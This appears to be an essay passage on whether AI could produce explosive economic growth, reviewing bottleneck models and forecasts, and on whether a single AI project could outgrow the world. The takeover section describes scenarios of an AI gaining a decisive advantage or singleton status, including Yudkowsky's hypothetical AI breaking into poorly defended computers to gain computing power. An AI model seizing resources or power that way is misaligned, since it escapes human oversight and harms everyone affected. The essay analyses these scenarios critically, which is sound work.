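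A robot population that reproduces itself also needn't keep growing. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes between robots that only human-run industry can make and robots that can make more robots than wear out. Even the second kind can level off at a fixed number if production gets harder as the population grows. Their numbers keep growing only if production doesn't get harder or the robots make it easier. Binder's calculation includes little of this slowing effect. He finds that metals are plentiful and that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much costlier ore would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, so he also calculates growth without fossil fuels.

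Computer chips might be a more serious limit. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that the chip industry could double its most advanced production every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that expanding the sector's production could make up for its long lead times. This argument works for an economy already designed to grow fast, but it doesn't establish how quickly today's chipmakers could reach that point.

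The first doubling would be slower in any case. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. He projects that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

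That would be a sharp break with the present trend. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot production now doubles about every three years, averaged over all types. Humanoid robots are a small part of that production, at a little under 20,000 a year. The supply of precision gears would allow 500,000, about 30 times as many, though Epoch AI expects that limit to rise. To reach 20 million a year in five years, humanoid production would have to double about every six months. Small industries have grown that fast, and investors would have strong reasons to fund the expansion, but it would require new factories for parts that few companies make now.

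Biology shows that physical things can copy themselves much faster. A population of fruit flies, which have brains, senses and limbs, can double its total weight in less than a week under ideal conditions, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. This is the best physical argument that a doubling time of weeks, like the one Hanson extrapolated, isn't impossible, but it falls far short of showing that people or AIs could build an industrial economy on the same principle.

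Binder's figures also measure physical output, and he deliberately doesn't convert them into GDP. When machines make goods much cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, so those goods count for less in total output. American farming became far more productive over the last century and now makes up less than 1% of US GDP. An automated economy could similarly double its output of steel, robots and electricity every year while GWP took much longer to double.

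## What could keep world growth slow

As automation makes some goods cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever stays scarce. A scarce task that is hard to replace is a bottleneck, and it limits output no matter how abundant everything else becomes. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), bottlenecks are the main reason economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do.

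### An economy with two tasks

Suppose an economy produces only houses, and a house takes two equally weighted tasks, design and building. How well more of one can make up for less of the other depends on the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of one half, firms respond to a 10% fall in the relative price of designs by using only about 5% more design for each unit of building. With x units of design and z units of building, the CES formula then gives an output of

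Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/z).

If x and z are both 1, output is 1. If AI makes designs ten times as abundant while building stays the same, output rises to 1.82. With a hundred times as many designs, it rises to 1.98. Even if design, which is half of this economy, became infinitely productive, output would only double to 2.

Additional design raises output by less as designs become more abundant, because design's share of spending falls. That share starts at 50%, so 1% more design raises output by 0.5%. Once designs are ten times as abundant, the share is 9%, and another 1% raises output by only 0.09%.

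The doubling assumes that the designers stop working. If they all become builders, and are as good as the existing ones, building doubles too and output rises to 4. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain from automating nine-tenths of tasks includes this shift of workers to the remaining tasks. Without it, the gain would be tenfold.

### Why automation hasn't sped up growth

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as the latest stage in a long process of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold growth down even when machines do nearly everything else. This would explain how automation could continue for two centuries without speeding up growth or greatly changing machine owners' share of income. Each newly automated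 task increases that share, while the falling cost of older automated tasks reduces it. Aghion and his co-authors still found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

American growth has stayed at about 2% a year since the early 1970s, even though computers have become vastly more powerful. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s.

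Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines. Growth came mostly from moving more tasks to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people. They got the task shares by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call heroic, so the exact percentages deserve little trust.

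They then calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work for free, assuming that this work makes up about a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, lower than in the example with houses, output rises by less than a fifth. It rises by half at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triples at 0.75. These figures leave out any gain from moving people into the remaining jobs. If all the former office workers did those jobs as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a rise of nearly 80% at an elasticity of 0.3. Spread over twenty years, that big one-time gain would add only about three percentage points a year to growth.

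For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate two extreme cases of an economy in which automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research leads to more automation.

| | Machines improve as in private business | All machines improve as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
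| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Long-run outcome | 19% a year, approached very slowly | infinite income around 2060 |

In the slow case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. The fast case starts at about twice the actual US growth rate, so it assumes a jump in growth that hasn't happened yet. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers change between versions.

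The slow case also isn't permanently slow. Its long-run growth rate is

growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth and Φ is the strength of the loop between output, research and automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 and assume population growth of 1% a year, which gives 19%. If Φ were 0.8, long-run growth would be 4%, and above 1 it would explode. If the population stopped growing, the formula would give no long-run growth at all. So the model is a poor guide to where growth ends up, and its more robust result is that the acceleration takes decades.

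### Which tasks are left, and for how long

Growth then depends on the tasks that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti's examples are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If people always have to do a few per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year, but if machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow scenario, the two cases look the same for 75 years.

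In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth can't speed up until AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu accept the same logic but draw a more hopeful conclusion, because it makes the last tasks the most valuable to automate. If the elasticity is again one half, automated tasks become free, and workers move to whatever tasks are left, then automating 1% of all tasks each year raises output by 2% in the first year. Output grows by 4% a year when half the tasks are left and by 31% when 8% are left. With automation advancing at this steady pace, growth would look unimpressive for most of a century and then become explosive.

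The end of that path is too optimistic, because no real task becomes free and a programmer can't easily retrain as a nurse. But the path does show why slow growth during partial automation is weak evidence about growth near full automation. It also shows why someone who expects AI to automate tasks quickly won't be persuaded by a model fitted to data from the past 70 years.

Coey argues that three omissions would make growth in Jones and Tonetti's model too slow if AI becomes a good substitute for people. First, research in the model improves machines at every task through a single stock of ideas, while real firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. Second, the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. Third, it has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey admits that suggesting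 extensions is much easier than building them, and nobody knows how much difference they would make. Research on a bottleneck may also fail. Hospitals have always had a reason to make nursing cheaper, but it still takes a lot of nurses.

### Nine objections and their answers

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI that can do nearly all human work might still not produce explosive growth this century, and judge how likely each one is to prevent it.

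| Objection | Would it prevent explosive growth? | Their main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Restrictions would have to hold worldwide for decades |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | These limits are real but distant |
| Automation is gradual | Unlikely | It should take 40 years at most once AI noticeably affects growth |
| AI is too unreliable to use unsupervised | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
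| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Counting free online content would have added only 0.03 points a year to US growth |
| Research gets too hard | Very unlikely | Enough new AI workers could produce explosive growth without new technology |
| People prefer human services | Very unlikely | Output could rise eightfold even if people kept a quarter of tasks |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them let an economy manufacture workers |
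| Physics limits growth | Very unlikely | The economy is nowhere near those limits |

Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to apply, the chance that at least one does can be large. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each "unlikely" meant 15%, each "very unlikely" meant 5%, and the objections were independent, the chance that none applied would be only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are correlated, which makes it more likely that none applies. For example, if AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will get around several bottlenecks at once. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

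**Regulation** is probably a more serious objection than their rating suggests. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control because states wanted them so much, rather than with nuclear power, which regulation held back. The comparison works for training AI systems, since better algorithms keep making training cheaper and harder to police. It works less well for using them, because a law that requires a doctor's signature or a human judge can be enforced without monitoring computers, and it leaves the kind of bottleneck that limits output. Places with looser rules might prosper and others might imitate them, but countries have tolerated large income gaps for generations without copying their richer neighbours' institutions.

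Local opposition can also slow AI development itself. It led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

**Physical experiments** take time that better thinking can't always shorten. A trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years, and if two theories differ only in what a larger particle collider would find, testing them requires building it. AI could choose experiments better and run more of them in parallel, which helps most where each one is quick. Even AI research depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. An attempt to measure whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing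 for experiments was inconclusive.

**Energy and land** limit how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could start. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the land needed rose in proportion to output, output could grow about 67-fold before running out of habitable land, which would take 16 years at 30% a year.

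Growth sped up about thirtyfold from the farming era before a new bottleneck, slow population growth, stopped the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as one bottleneck in 1.5 orders of magnitude of acceleration, and get a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold again. They lower this estimate because returns to labour and capital together currently seem well above what an acceleration requires. One past bottleneck is too little evidence for a precise percentage, but the calculation is a reason not to dismiss an obstacle because nobody has identified it.

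**Adopting new technology** gets harder as change speeds up. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply output by about 700. If most of that came from new inventions, the world would have to replace its transport, power grids and factories several times within one career, and the people who own or operate the old ones would resist.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that incomes could rise a great deal without new goods if ordinary people lived as the richest do now. World output is about $15,000 per person. Raising everyone's consumption to $1 million a year would require a 70-fold increase, which would take about 16 years at 30% annual growth. This argument works well for houses, tutoring and medical advice, but less well for things the rich buy whose supply can't grow, such as land by the sea or other people's attention.

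The speed of construction that explosive growth would require has no precedent either. China sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a best year of around 15%. The whole world would have to grow twice as fast as China did in its best year, though it would have AI and robots to help build.

**Falling returns to research** may slow progress most in AI itself, where Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem as in the economy with two tasks. Suppose training an AI system takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing. If AI researchers cut the computing needed for one of them to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some processes also have a ceiling. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. Progress could therefore come in spurts that end when the easy improvements have been made, unless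 AI can also make the hard ones.

Better algorithms may also require more computing power. Past improvements have helped large systems more than small ones, so progress on algorithms might stall if computing power stopped growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that favor large systems because computing power was growing and they had no reason to look for others.

### Forecasts from a tenth of a point to 30%

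The economist Daron Acemoglu made the lowest prominent forecast, estimating in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points instead. At the other end, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Charles Jones allows for and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

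Business leaders' expectations are close to the lower end. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years.

| Forecast | Date | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Extra productivity growth over a decade | under 0.1 points a year |
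| Executives in the survey | 2026 | Extra output of their firms over three years | 0.8% in total |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Extra productivity growth over a decade | 0.7 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | March 2026 | Growth in US income per person | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | March 2026 | Growth in US income per person | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Davidson | 2021 | GWP growth above 30% this century, given advanced enough AI | 30% chance |
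| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | GWP growth above 30% this century, given AGI | about even odds |
| Bayesian Investor | July 2026 | Economic growth by 2040 | at least 30% |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Acemoglu's covers ten years, while those by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu cover the rest of the century and assume that the necessary AI arrives. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance this century and accepts Erdil and Besiroglu's odds would give explosive growth through AGI only a 25% chance.

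Some surveys forecast AI progress rather than GDP. In a study published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction, gave a median of 8%.

Researchers disagree about how well one task can make up for another. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, but that range measures how easily capital replaces labour overall. It includes firms' ability to switch whole tasks from workers to machines, so it probably overstates how easily tasks substitute for each other. Jones and Tonetti's figure therefore seems closer to right. But a low elasticity restrains growth only while people still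 do important tasks, and the wider disagreement is about how soon AI could do them. Past data on automation can't settle that, because they come from machines that couldn't learn most jobs.

### Output and AI research in 2026

The IMF's figures show no speed-up in world growth so far, and nine in ten of the surveyed executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This is good evidence that AI has not yet had a large effect. It is weaker evidence about what happens if automation continues, as the example of automating 1% of tasks a year shows.

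AI companies report much larger effects on their own research. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues got their figure of 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index by spreading this fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2–4% a point over the same range.

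The threshold of 15%, above which AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both tripled each year. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold, and a tenfold gain would lower the threshold to about 7%. At that level, the fourfold gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the gains in METR's survey would still be too small.

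Spending provides a separate check. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2023 data which imply that one index point is worth as much as running roughly 15–30% more AI researchers. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, AI researchers' share of its research effort should match their share of the budget. If they take up a tenth of the budget, an extra point would raise research effort by only 1.5–3%. To reach the 15% threshold, the company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers.

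That share appears to be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. A company chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI spending rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and a company could easily spend far more on AI than the resulting discoveries are worth.

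In a more informative test, Anthropic compared its AI's decisions about research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. People might have expected choosing what to try next to be one of the tasks that remained a bottleneck. However, Anthropic ran this comparison itself, on its own models.

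On balance, the evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development but can't yet sustain an acceleration on its own. However, in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and one of his co-authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even that might not speed up the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that most work requires. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so it could keep getting better at designing AI while remaining poor at nursing or running a building site. This gap might not last, because a narrow system could discover an algorithm that learns new jobs from very few examples.

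## Could a single AI project outgrow everyone else?

Accelerating AI research wouldn't necessarily favour one developer, because better AI might help every laboratory about equally. Bostrom and Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that one project could come to outweigh the rest of the world. Hanson found this so hard to believe that he ended his 2014 post by asking readers what he was missing.

### Bostrom's four steps

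Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* runs as follows:

1. At first, people do most of the work of improving an AI system. At a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement.
2. The system then goes from the ability of one person to that of all humanity combined. By Bostrom's definitions, which AI Impacts lists, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He expected a fast or moderate one.
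3. Rival projects are months or years behind, so the first project may finish its takeoff before the second one starts.
4. The first project then has a decisive strategic advantage. The project, or the AI itself, uses it to become a "singleton", a single decision-maker strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

The third step compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. If the nearest rival is six months behind and a takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before the rival begins. If a takeoff lasts five years, the two projects go through nearly all of it together. According to KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter, leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. Bostrom expected the gap to be smaller if ideas leaked out, or if a government regulated the leader or seized its gains.

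Bostrom also thought the winning project might be small. If published research already contained most of the necessary insights, a small team could put them together. He added that a handful of people could control even a huge project, since the people who build a system need not be the ones who control it.

Reaching the crossover, where an AI system contributes as much to its own progress as everyone else does, wouldn't by itself put a project far ahead. KatjaGrace pointed out that until then most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. At the crossover, the system improves only twice as fast as it would from others' work alone. After that, its progress speeds up only if the returns to research are high enough.

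Self-improvement also has no obvious starting point. Ord uses the term for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. By that definition it has already begun, and no single developer has outgrown the rest of the world.

### Why Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argued for a local explosion six years before Bostrom's book came out. It gives several reasons, and the main one is recursion. An investor who uses the interest on a bond to buy more bonds receives more interest each year, instead of the same amount. An AI that rewrote its own program would reinvest its intelligence in the same way. Yudkowsky expected this process either to fizzle out or to explode, because only a very precise rate of diminishing returns would hold it to a pace that people could follow.

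One commenter answered that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. Another, Phil, asked how someone who thinks the path can't be calculated can rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers can estimate how small a region an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth even if they can't predict its exact course. But Phil also pointed out that people do the early work and human industry makes the parts, so AI progress starts at a human pace. This weakens Yudkowsky's reply, which would be a good answer if progress could start at any speed.

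Yudkowsky's example of a sudden threshold was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago built in 1942 from alternating layers of graphite and uranium. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that each splitting atom would cause, on average, at least one more to split once the pile had between 56 and 57 layers. The reaction dies out below that point and grows above it, so a small addition can have an enormous effect. The example doesn't show whether AI has such a threshold or where it is. A threshold also doesn't keep rivals out, since anyone else with 57 layers would have had a working reactor too.

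He thought human evolution hinted that a few last changes may have turned a fairly clever ape into something far more powerful. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, by the figure he used, and their brains have much the same areas, but only humans build technological civilisations. He called the comparison only a light suggestion, since the two lines split about five million years ago, long enough for many separate adaptations.

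An AI might also get a sudden increase in computing power. Yudkowsky imagined one running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already planned. In his example, it then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet or legally rents more machines. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make such a system improve itself ten times as fast, cutting the fifty years to five. A takeoff within weeks would require the AI to use the extra power to find improvements that made it much better at finding more.

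His other two reasons concern knowledge that researchers still lack. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, and the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. If researchers discovered late how to make computers think, they would already have fast hardware to use. Yudkowsky also expected a jump when an AI became good enough at AI theory to rewrite the field's standard textbook, because it could then redesign every part of itself.

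Hanson described the resulting scenario as about sixty doublings in roughly a week, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky rejected that description in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He expected some years of growth to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the AI mastered nanotechnology, and further growth after that. He also said that a takeoff lasting two years would be fast enough for his argument. If a millionfold improvement took two years, the AI would double its ability about every five weeks. That is much easier to believe than every 2.8 hours, but it gives everyone else two years to copy the AI, steal it or shut it down.

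### Hanson's reply

Hanson defined intelligence differently, as average ability over many mental tasks. He thought that brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, specialised parts that each do something useful. A system that performs well over a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To innovate much better than the rest of the world, a project would need much better versions of most of them. Hanson thought a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce nearly enough innovation to do this.

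The rest of the world would also be improving its software, and would benefit from the same feedback from better programming tools. Cheaper hardware, which Hanson considered the main driver of new software, is also available to everyone.

Refusing to share its tools would be expensive for a project. Suppose a company employs 100 programmers and invents a tool that doubles their output. If it keeps the tool secret, it gains the work of 100 more programmers. If ten million programmers elsewhere use the tool and pay the company just 1% of the value of their extra output, it can hire 100,000 more. Secrecy would make sense only if the company expected to gain much more from staying ahead than from selling the tool.

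Hanson also doubted that a brilliant overall design could replace all this work. As an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do enormously better than another, and getting many details right had mattered more. He did not think a project could specialise in innovation or learning in general, because to be much better at learning, it would have to be much better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

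He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Knowing only that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal, they might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to rule the city. Industry actually required thousands of inventions and thousands of people in different places.

A single good idea sometimes reorganises things that already exist, as the shipping container did when it transformed world trade without any new physics. This example fits Hanson's view at least as well as Bostrom's, because the container took decades to spread, ports and shipping lines everywhere gained from it, and its inventor didn't end up with most of the world's trade.

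Hanson's best historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start in understanding an important technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and other people developed his ideas. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

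Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged, while an AI could improve its own ability to think. Because of this difference, Engelbart's case is weak evidence about an AI that can already do research as well as its designers. It is better evidence about the years before that, when people still do most of the work of improving AI.

Hanson listed conditions under which the best of several competitors does far better than the others, such as when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when little information leaks out. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added another factor, how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. But they disagreed about how strongly these conditions would apply to AI.

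In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson focused on the number of crucial choices in designing a mind. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact, because about 30,000 genes specify the whole body. (Later counts are nearer 20,000, which slightly strengthens his argument.) He guessed that AI needed about ten more deep insights, rather than one or a thousand. Hanson replied that a mind is more like New York, which is powerful because it contains so many people and businesses. He said a better-planned city in the desert would attract few New Yorkers. He accepted that humans had outcompeted every other species, but attributed most of our present power to the culture we have accumulated since. He argued that a group of people with improved brains, alone in a forest, would still lose to the rest of us.

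This is a good argument against an AI that starts with almost no knowledge and has no outside contact. It is much weaker against an AI that can read everything people have published, because it starts with much of the accumulated culture.

Hanson didn't think a local explosion was impossible, and he was glad some people were working on it. In 2014 he also allowed for a sudden gain from brain emulations, computer copies of particular human brains. An emulation would be nearly useless until it worked, and then it could do the same jobs as the original person. The first working emulation would move much existing intelligence into a machine at once, so nobody would have to invent the thousands of modules. Bostrom thought ordinary software would probably come first. He also thought a later software explosion would produce a singleton even if emulations didn't.

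### A 10,000-fold gain in productivity

In a 2014 guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group on *Superintelligence*, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because they are more useful when more people use them, so a small group gains by selling or leasing what it has. Wartime secrecy is an exception, but even then countries form coalitions and share technology within them. He concluded that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

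When a commenter called this requirement too strong, Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest share of world output. In today's economy, that increase would turn $1 billion into $10 trillion, or about 8% of GWP. Matching everyone else would take a 120,000-fold increase, which is the 17 doublings in the overtaking formula. A 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

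The number makes more sense for research than for total output. The world spends roughly 2% of GWP on research, or about $2.4 trillion a year. If a billion-dollar research team became 10,000 times as productive, it would do about four times as much research as everyone else combined while remaining a small part of the economy. The team would pass Hanson's test of innovating faster than the world, but it would still have to turn its discoveries into factories or weapons before others copied them.

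The commenter, diegocaleiro, argued that a project wouldn't need half of world output to win. Controlling a critical fraction, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. It could also steal what it didn't produce. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which requires a lot of equipment and people. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize the world's. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict against a completely unprepared world, but he expected the world to prepare before human-level AI looked plausible.

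The critical-fraction argument is right about what power requires, and military history gives it some support. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Situational Awareness on the competition between states for superintelligence, compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. In a ground war of 100 hours, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000, mainly because the coalition had better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons. But the coalition also had far larger economies behind it, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is more useful for a superpower with a technological lead than for a company without an army.

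The atomic bomb is closer to the examples Bostrom had in mind. For four years the United States was the only country with one, and it didn't take over the world. One commenter in the reading group thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The American government had the bombs, and KatjaGrace noted that any small group within the project would have found it hard to dominate the world with them. Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to be more willing than a human group to use such an advantage. If he is right, American restraint is limited evidence about what an AI would do.

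Christiano thought a sudden change in what resources are worth was a more realistic danger. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research abruptly became far more valuable than everything else. But if investors and governments saw the change coming, they would buy into the company or build competitors beforehand. A surprise would therefore favour a single winner much more than an equally large change that people expected.

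A very capable AI also wouldn't necessarily give any one project control. If thousands of organisations run copies of the same system for their own purposes, the copies together could be more capable than humanity without acting as a unit. KatjaGrace considered this the usual outcome for new technologies.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over from Hanson as the leading defender of gradual change. In 2018 he proposed that a takeoff would be slow if world output doubled over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Similarly, output would double over eight years before it first doubled over two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

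Christiano argued that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. The earlier systems might produce growth of, say, 50% a year, and he expected the gap to last years rather than months. Although he argued for a slow takeoff, he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

The test measures how suddenly growth speeds up, which is easy to confuse with how uneven growth is. The table applies the test to four invented cases, using the strict reading, in which the four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Each case starts with world output at $120 trillion and doubling every 20 years.

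| What happens | Slow takeoff by Christiano's test? | Who does most of the producing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth speeds up everywhere over several decades | Yes | Many |
| Growth everywhere jumps at once to a doubling every six months | No | Many |
| A $70 billion project doubles every six months, everyone else every 20 years | No | One project |
| The same project doubles every year for 12 years, then every six months | Yes | One project |

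In the third case, the first one-year doubling begins just before the end of year 5, while the first four-year doubling ends about three months into year 6. In the fourth, a four-year doubling runs from about year 7 to year 11, and the first one-year doubling begins about six months later, so the takeoff counts as slow even though the project produces about 60% of world output by year 12.

A slow takeoff would still be some evidence against a small project winning by surprise. By the time world output had doubled in four years, firms and governments would presumably be using powerful AI widely, so a new project would have to outgrow a much stronger world. A slow takeoff would be weaker evidence against a win by a large company or country that had led the acceleration from the beginning.

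The test could also miss a local explosion. Diegocaleiro gave the example of a person who becomes 10,000 times better at building houses but builds only one, for himself, and so adds nothing to the local market. An AI project that spent all its effort on improving its own software would likewise add little to measured output until it sold something or used its abilities against others. If it took power before its progress showed up in growth figures, Christiano's test would not detect the explosion in time.

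*Thomas Larsen's Shortform* calls "fast" and "slow" takeoff unclear concepts and argues that AI safety debates should rely on them less, partly because people define them differently. That seems right for arguments about concentration of power. Gross world product can be the same whether everyone has the technology or only a single project does, so these arguments need separate evidence about who has it.

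### What large AI models changed

Hanson and Yudkowsky first debated this question before anyone had built the large general-purpose models that now dominate AI. These models have weakened arguments on both sides.

Hanson's expectation of slow, piecemeal progress has held up badly. In 2014 he thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. But developers no longer have to write or improve each module separately, because a single training process can make a model better at programming, translation and biology at the same time. In Anthropic's own test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview already did better than human researchers more often than not. That falls well short of human-level ability at everything, but a century now looks much too long.

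Hanson argued in the 2019 interview that innovation comes mostly in many small pieces and so isn't "lumpy". The most-cited papers in any field receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, and locomotives have improved through many steps since about 1800, with the largest jumps accounting for only a small part of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but no larger than others in 70 years of computing. Citations are a doubtful measure of lumpiness, because they show how often researchers mention an idea, not how much it improves a machine. Hanson said examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

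The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is a fairly good candidate for the kind of large innovation Yudkowsky expected. Most leading language models use some version of it, and it made much larger models practical. That counts against Hanson's view that architecture makes little difference. But because Google published the design, its competitors could build on it too, so even an innovation this large can spread as widely as Hanson expected.

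Hanson was closer to right about content. He said in 2011 that machines would somehow have to acquire what people have in their heads, and training on enormous amounts of human writing does part of that. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed AI to need far less data and computing than a person does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, counting both more hardware and better algorithms. Future designs might be much more efficient, so Yudkowsky could still be right about what is possible, but he was wrong if he expected the first powerful general systems to be that efficient.

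Large models resemble the brain emulations for which Hanson made an exception, because both transfer a great deal of human knowledge into a machine without anyone having to rediscover it. Unlike emulations, though, large models were useful long before they worked well, so companies could sell early versions and competitors could see what was coming. This removes much of the surprise that made emulations a plausible route to a sudden gain.

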